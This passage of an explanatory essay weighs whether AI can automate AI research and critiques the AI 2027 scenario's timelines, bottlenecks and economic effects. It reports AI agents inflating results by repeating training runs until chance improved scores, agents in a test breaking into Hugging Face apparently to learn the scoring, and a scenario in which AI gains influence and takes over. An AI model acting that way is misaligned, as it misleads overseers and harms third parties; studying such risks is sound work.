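Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had six days, much less time than the graders had spent themselves, though the agents did not use all their time and money. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon escape human control. To check whether OpenClaw had caused the mistakes, they repeated the study of tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in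 OpenAI's own program, Codex. That agent made most of the same mistakes, except that it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

The study shows that these agents had poor research judgement, but not why. Reed would blame a lack of experience. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or stuck to their first conclusions. More practice might fix either problem, and so might a better model with no more experience.

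### What newer models changed

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, ran a similar test with a numerical measure of success. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time each and asked them to invent a better way to train a model after its main training run. They compared the results with a method that people published after the models' training data ended. Sol achieved 35 per cent of that method's gains on a generous reading, or 15 per cent after adjusting for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Even Sol's gains seem to have come from copying older methods.

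Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Kirgis and colleagues had found no such exaggeration, and their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The difference may be an example of Goodhart's law, because Owen and Bye's agents had a score to raise, but the studies differed in too many other ways to be sure.

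GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Owen and Bye had finished. The two models' training data probably included the human method, but neither model matched its results, although Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding it. Agents therefore have trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out. Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better on the task than models from a year earlier would have.

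In a much larger study late in 2026, 936 AI agents chose their own hypotheses within broad themes and each wrote a paper. The agents' papers scored higher than human ones for rigour and clarity in a blind comparison, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*. But only 20 per cent introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89 per cent of the human papers. Without human direction, the agents tended to test small variations on existing work.

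Newer models help people more with well-defined tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to speed up a training program as much as people using Claude Opus 4.6 did in eight hours. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried those two models, the best public ones in November, on Epoch AI's everyday tasks. Both fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with Fable 5 and other newer models.

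Poor judgement would matter less if companies could improve AI mainly by raising scores that a program can check. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, two members of Kirgis's team argue that improving AI this way would speed up some work, such as making models more efficient, but would not cause an explosion. Nobody knows how much of AI progress depends on open-ended research. METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast, which shows that AI can already speed up progress a good deal while people still make most of the judgements.

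## From faster AI research to a changed world: the AI 2027 scenario and its critics

Even if AI took over AI research and made it ten or fifty times as fast, that alone would change nothing outside the data centre. The new systems would still have to reach the companies and governments that could use them, and building anything physical would still require machines, materials and people. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) worked through the whole sequence in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Its readers include US Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

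Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. He and his co-authors meant the story as a forecast, though not a precise one. Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as a story with so many details can be. When they published it in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

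### Nine months inside a data centre

By March 2027 in the story, OpenBrain has an AI that matches its best engineer at any coding task and works much faster and more cheaply. By December it has one that is much better than the best human at every kind of thinking. The table shows how much faster algorithms improve during this period than they would if OpenBrain's researchers worked without AI.

| Date in the story | State of AI | Pace of algorithmic progress |
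|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Useful coding assistant | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Almost as good as the best research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Does most of the research | 10 times |
| August 2027 | Superhuman at every task in AI research | 25 times |
| September 2027 | 300,000 copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person | 50 times |

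Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that AI research needs experiments and data as well as thought. In March, OpenBrain's AI coders do the work of 1.5 million of the best human coders, but progress is only four times as fast because coding is only one part of research. In June, the company uses a quarter of its computing power for experiments and 6 per cent to run its AI researchers. It also pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks, which suggests that data is scarce too. By September, its 300,000 AI copies are equivalent to 15 million researchers working at human speed, but a shortage of chips for experiments limits progress to 50 times its normal pace.

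A fiftyfold speedup is still high. If the formula for combining thought with chips gives each equal weight and sets *ρ* at −0.2, more thought alone can make progress at most 32 times as fast. For the scenario to hold, thought would have to replace experiments more easily than that value of *ρ* implies, or researchers would have to be good enough to get far more out of each experiment.

Such speeds don't last in the scenario, however. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of an AI that makes progress 100 times as fast as human researchers. The cost of training a given model would then halve every few days, but perhaps only five to ten times in all. If human researchers would have exhausted a method after five to ten years, the AI would exhaust it after 18 to 37 days.

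Kokotajlo and colleagues dated each step by estimating how long people would need for it without AI, then shortening that time to allow for AI's help. They thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

### Robots and factories

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the story for general readers, distinguishes bottlenecks in AI research from bottlenecks in automation. A shortage of chips slows research, while regulations and the time it takes to build factories slow the use of AI in the economy. If both bottlenecks are strong, progress would take decades, with slightly smarter AI automating a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and the added output making AI slightly smarter again. *AI 2027* assumes that smarter researchers can make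 up for the shortage by using chips more efficiently, so superintelligence arrives before the economy has changed much.

In *AI 2027*, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, where the AI plans everything and governments waive the usual rules. The AI has too few robots at first, so it directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. The workers convert existing factories to make robots, which then help build better factories. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

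China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Here's how robots and AI are already reshaping the Chinese economy*, so the whole world installed fewer than 590,000. The scenario's million robots a month is more than twenty times that rate, although its robots are of many kinds. Reaching it would require output to double more than four times. Kokotajlo and colleagues think a robot economy on its own would double in about a year, so this would take more than four years. In the scenario it takes about one year because the zones trade with the rest of the economy and take over existing factories, as governments did in the Second World War.

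Even in that war, conversion took time. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941 and did not reach its goal of a bomber an hour until 1944. A superintelligent manager would make fewer mistakes than Ford, but it would still have to wait for machine tools and for concrete, which takes about four weeks to reach its design strength.

The one-year doubling estimate is also rough. Its main support is that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a factory that reproduces itself has to make presses, computer chips and buildings, which are harder to make than cars. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that some plants and insects double their numbers in weeks, so very advanced robots might eventually double in less than a year. They admit this is all hard to predict.

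In *AI 2027*, new drugs appear every week in 2028 and pass through the American regulator faster than ever, but still very slowly. Yet by late 2029, only two years after superintelligence, most diseases have cures. The story does not explain how the AI shortened human trials so much. In the comments on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader asked how long a real superintelligence would need to cure all diseases and reverse ageing. The forecasters replied that they had put much less effort into such predictions because they matter less for decisions.

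### How the dates have moved

Kokotajlo and colleagues have revised their forecast in both directions. In July 2025 they moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by a year and a half. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo expected AI to take longer to code on its own than he had first thought.

But by April 2026 he had moved his forecast earlier. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, gives his median date for an automated coder as mid-2028 instead of late 2029. A company has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software, which is a slightly lower bar than the superhuman coder in the story.

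In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead added a forecast based on how much AI speeds up coding. They assume that the extra speed, meaning the speed-up minus one, grows exponentially. The wait for an automated coder is then

*doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) / (speed-up now − 1))*

Kokotajlo guesses that AI now makes coders twice as fast, that the extra speed (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. On these guesses, the automated coder would arrive after 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months, in May 2028. Today's speed-up is uncertain, and a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low. Starting from 1.2 would delay the automated coder by about a year.

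The three forecasters also compared the scenario with events and found that AI had advanced at about 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. They calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if AI advanced at 75 per cent of that pace, and in early 2028 at 60 per cent. Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident because different methods gave him similar dates, but he chose many of the inputs himself. Halstead gives a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030.

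They now think the steps after the automated coder will probably take longer than their model used to predict. The earlier version left out the time needed to retrain an AI with better algorithms, which is part of what Toby Ord calls the generation time. Including it lowered the estimated probability of a very fast intelligence explosion.

### What the story got right about 2026

The forecasters think their chapter on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was very accurate. The best Chinese models were four to six months behind the American ones, about the same gap as in the story. But China had not merged its AI companies into a single national project. In the story, OpenBrain could by now keep out criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, while the real Anthropic and OpenAI were not secure even against current AI agents. Public concern about AI had not changed in the survey the forecasters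 had picked to track it.

After this assessment, METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled. In the scenario, AI has doubled the pace of algorithmic progress by about the end of 2026. Algorithms account for half of all AI progress in the scenario, so overall progress is 1.5 times as fast. On this measure Anthropic may be slightly ahead of OpenBrain, though METR's index may exaggerate the general improvement.

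Since August, the three forecasters have given dates for what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically possible. They deliberately leave out any government attempt to slow it down, so their dates are earlier than if they expected such an attempt to succeed.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

In *AI 2027*, the economy also changes far more slowly than AI research. By October 2027, OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week. Yet AI does only a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, and unemployment has risen by one percentage point, according to a footnote.

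Cunningham and colleagues explain how such a gap could arise. They distinguish narrow capabilities, the skills that improve algorithms, from broad ones, the skills that raise economic output. The feedback condition for accelerating research depends only on the narrow capabilities, so an AI could keep getting better at making training cheaper while hardly improving at nursing, selling houses or running a chemical plant.

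Whether the broad skills also accelerate depends on how much they gain from better algorithms. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms at first improves broad skills by 0.5 per cent, but later by only 0.2 per cent because the AI has run out of data on practical work. If faster research has by then doubled the pace at which algorithms improve, broad skills still improve at only 80 per cent of their earlier pace (2 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.8).

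Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it in work that a computer can check, such as software, games and mathematics, and warn that breakthroughs there may come alongside sluggish progress in messier fields. The evidence from 2026 so far fits that description. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, but Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

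The gap could close suddenly if an AI aimed only at better test scores invented a way to learn from very few examples, which would help it with every kind of work. Forethought expects an intelligence explosion to produce such an efficient learner, but Tom Reed doubts that AI could develop one inside a data centre.

Broad skills also matter for research in the long run because they bring in the money AI companies need to keep buying more computing power. Local opposition has already interfered with data-centre expansion. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that American developers cancelled at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years.

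### One slow step in a chain

Even if AI becomes good at most kinds of work, output may still grow slowly if the remaining work is essential. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed this problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Economists often call the tasks that hold back growth "weak links".

For example, a company might have to write, test and install each new feature of its software. The numbers below show how many features it can handle a week at each step.

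| What changes | Writing | Testing | Installing | Features delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 12 | 15 | 10 |
| AI writes 100 times as fast | 1,000 | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| AI also tests 100 times as fast | 1,000 | 1,200 | 15 | 15 |
| Spare staff double the rate of installing | 1,000 | 1,200 | 30 | 30 |

Writing code a hundred times as fast raises the company's output by only 20%. If testing also becomes a hundred times as fast, the gain rises to 50%. The company triples its original output only when it moves people to the step that AI has not improved. In a real economy, customers can often buy something else, so slow steps limit total output less than in this example, but they still limit it.

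Farming has become so productive that a few farmers with machines can feed a whole country, and food is now so cheap that farming makes up a small part of the economy. Further progress in farming therefore raises total output very little. AI could likewise make programming or legal research cheap and shrink their share of the economy, while people spend a growing share of their money on care homes and construction.

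Charles Jones uses this reasoning in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) to explain why even a very powerful AI could change the economy gradually. But the 2017 paper also works out conditions under which automation would make growth accelerate or even explode. If machines can eventually do every task, including building more machines, no human task is left to limit growth. So weak links can delay explosive growth for a long time, but they don't rule it out.

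Software already shows the pattern. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Some of the extra code may have improved each release, which a count of releases would miss, but people would probably have downloaded more of the new software if it were much more useful.

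### Forty years to rebuild a factory

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the slowest step is getting people and organisations to change how they work. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it will spread as earlier technologies did, though they expect its effects to rival those of the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan summarised their view in a July 2026 lecture at a leading machine-learning conference, published in AI as Normal Technology under the title *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).

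He described four stages: researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and finally whole industries reorganise around them, which he says takes decades. Even in software, one of the fastest industries to adopt AI, he thinks the final stage has hardly begun. That stage might end with companies writing their own programs instead of buying them, but nobody knows yet.

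Narayanan's main evidence is the electrification of factories. Factories used to have one big steam engine, which drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when they gave up the belts and arranged the machines to suit the flow of work. He says this took 40 years, because it also required new training, new ways of hiring and new labour laws.

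The comparison is weak in one respect, because a capable AI, unlike electricity, could help factories adopt it by designing the new layout, writing the training course and answering the workers' questions. *AI 2027* also avoids much of the delay by having its AI set up new factories in zones with few rules. New firms have no old habits to give up, but they still depend on the old economy for customers, suppliers and courts.

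Narayanan says the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He takes that possibility seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over it", because he does not believe any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work.

In November he, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani expanded on this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and accept that it might automate AI research, but they do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones, much like the gap between narrow and broad capabilities. If they are right, AI research could speed up a great deal, but most workplaces would still change only as fast as the people in them do.

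### An AI researcher's objections

Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open language model Tülu 3, objected to the scenario soon after it appeared, in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. He doubted both the intelligence explosion and its effects. In his view, AI companies treat new tests as training goals and pay for data that closely resembles the questions, so a steep rise in scores is weak evidence of general intelligence. Programs like AlphaGo became far better than people because they had to deal with nothing outside the game, but AI research is not a closed domain like that.

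Lambert described research as a messy process in which people look through the data, develop hunches and bet large amounts of computing power on them. While working on Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of instruction-following examples also made the model better at mathematics. He called this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily raising a score. He also thought companies had too few chips to let AI researchers spend billions of dollars' worth of computing on their own ideas.

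Some of Lambert's expectations now look wrong. He expected no obvious acceleration, but METR has since measured one at Anthropic. He did not expect AI to become superhuman in narrow fields, but it has since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. OpenAI now gives coding agents a much larger share of its research computing. The study by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that his point about judgement has held up better.

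Lambert's warning about robots also still stands. A language model produces text whatever the subject, but each kind of robot has different joints and motors and needs different commands. Parts wear out and surroundings change, so a robot's software needs constant retraining to maintain its performance. Lambert writes that progress in robotics has been a "slow grind", while *AI 2027* depends on it becoming extremely fast within a year of superintelligence.

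### Competition and borrowed hands

Supporters of the scenario respond to the argument from slow institutions by saying that competition pushes rivals to act quickly. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese militaries give AI more control because each fears how the other will use it, and both governments waive their rules for the same reason. Lambert himself thought competition was probably the main force behind AI progress in 2025.

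Revenue growth is also evidence for this. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, although the forecasters expect this to slow. Companies are buying AI very quickly, even if most executives see no effect on productivity yet. Fast sales are compatible with Narayanan's view, since electricity also spread for years before it made factories much more productive, but they make it less likely that firms will hold back on purpose.

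Competition speeds things up less when rivals gain nothing by skipping a step. A drug company that rushed its trials would not get approval, and a government worried about China could not make concrete set faster. Competition is best at reducing delays caused by rules and habits, which account for much of the delay that Narayanan describes.

Human workers also weaken the objection about robots. An AI without a body can pay people to act for it, as the one in the story does, so it could start before good humanoid robots exist. People already follow instructions from software when they drive for a taxi app or pick goods in a warehouse. But they work at human speed, and an AI thinking a hundred times as fast as its workers would spend most of its time waiting for them. So this reply supports a rapid industrial build-up over several years much better than one over a few months.

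### Whether people can relax

Kelly concluded that people could relax because a superhuman AI would not transform the world overnight. The delays in medicine and manufacturing support his premise, but his conclusion does not follow, because an AI could do great harm without transforming the world.

In *AI 2027*, people lose control of AI before the first special economic zone opens, and December 2027 is described as probably the last month when they had any plausible chance of keeping it. By then the AI has become a trusted adviser to OpenBrain and the government, through office politics and lobbying that the authors think an ordinary corporate lobbyist could manage. It has no robot army and has cured no disease. It kills almost everyone in mid-2030, when its factories need more land. Because the loss of control doesn't depend on robots, a reader can doubt every date for the robots and still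 find the events of 2027 worrying.

AI agents have already caused some real harm using only computers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR investigated the next month and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

Bottlenecks can even favour attackers. Finding the weaknesses in working cryptography took only mathematics, but replacing it will take months. Similarly, in biology, a new medicine has to be shown to be safe and effective in clinical trials and then approved, while someone who wants to hurt people can skip all of these steps. They would still need materials and practical skill, so physical bottlenecks give some protection.

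A slower explosion could also move too fast for governments. The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and it took more than three years to enter into force, in August 2024. If AI research ran at ten times its normal pace, it would make about 33 years of progress in that time. Cunningham and colleagues add that a small technical lead could become a large difference in power, so one company or country might gain a decisive advantage while legislators were still debating.

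Weak links also make the danger harder to see. Governments watch growth and unemployment closely, but if a few slow tasks hold back the economy, both could look normal while AI research accelerates sharply. Public concern is hard to judge too. In their update, Kokotajlo and his colleagues feel that people talk about AI far more than they did a year ago, but a reader replied that most of the public had never heard of the Hugging Face attack or had dismissed it as hype.

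Delay is still valuable because it gives people time to find out what is happening. METR needed about a year of data from Anthropic to show that progress had sped up, and nobody could have collected that much in an explosion lasting ten weeks. If new systems arrive months apart instead of days apart, researchers can test each one before the next arrives, and companies can fix any weaknesses the researchers find. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want governments to use the time to make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

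Kokotajlo and his colleagues don't want to rely on natural bottlenecks to provide that time. According to Axios, they proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open about their work and spreading power among more companies and countries. They had already written a second ending for *AI 2027* in which people stay in control. Both endings start in the same month with the same untrustworthy AI, and in the one where everybody dies, a committee of ten has voted 6–4 to keep using it.
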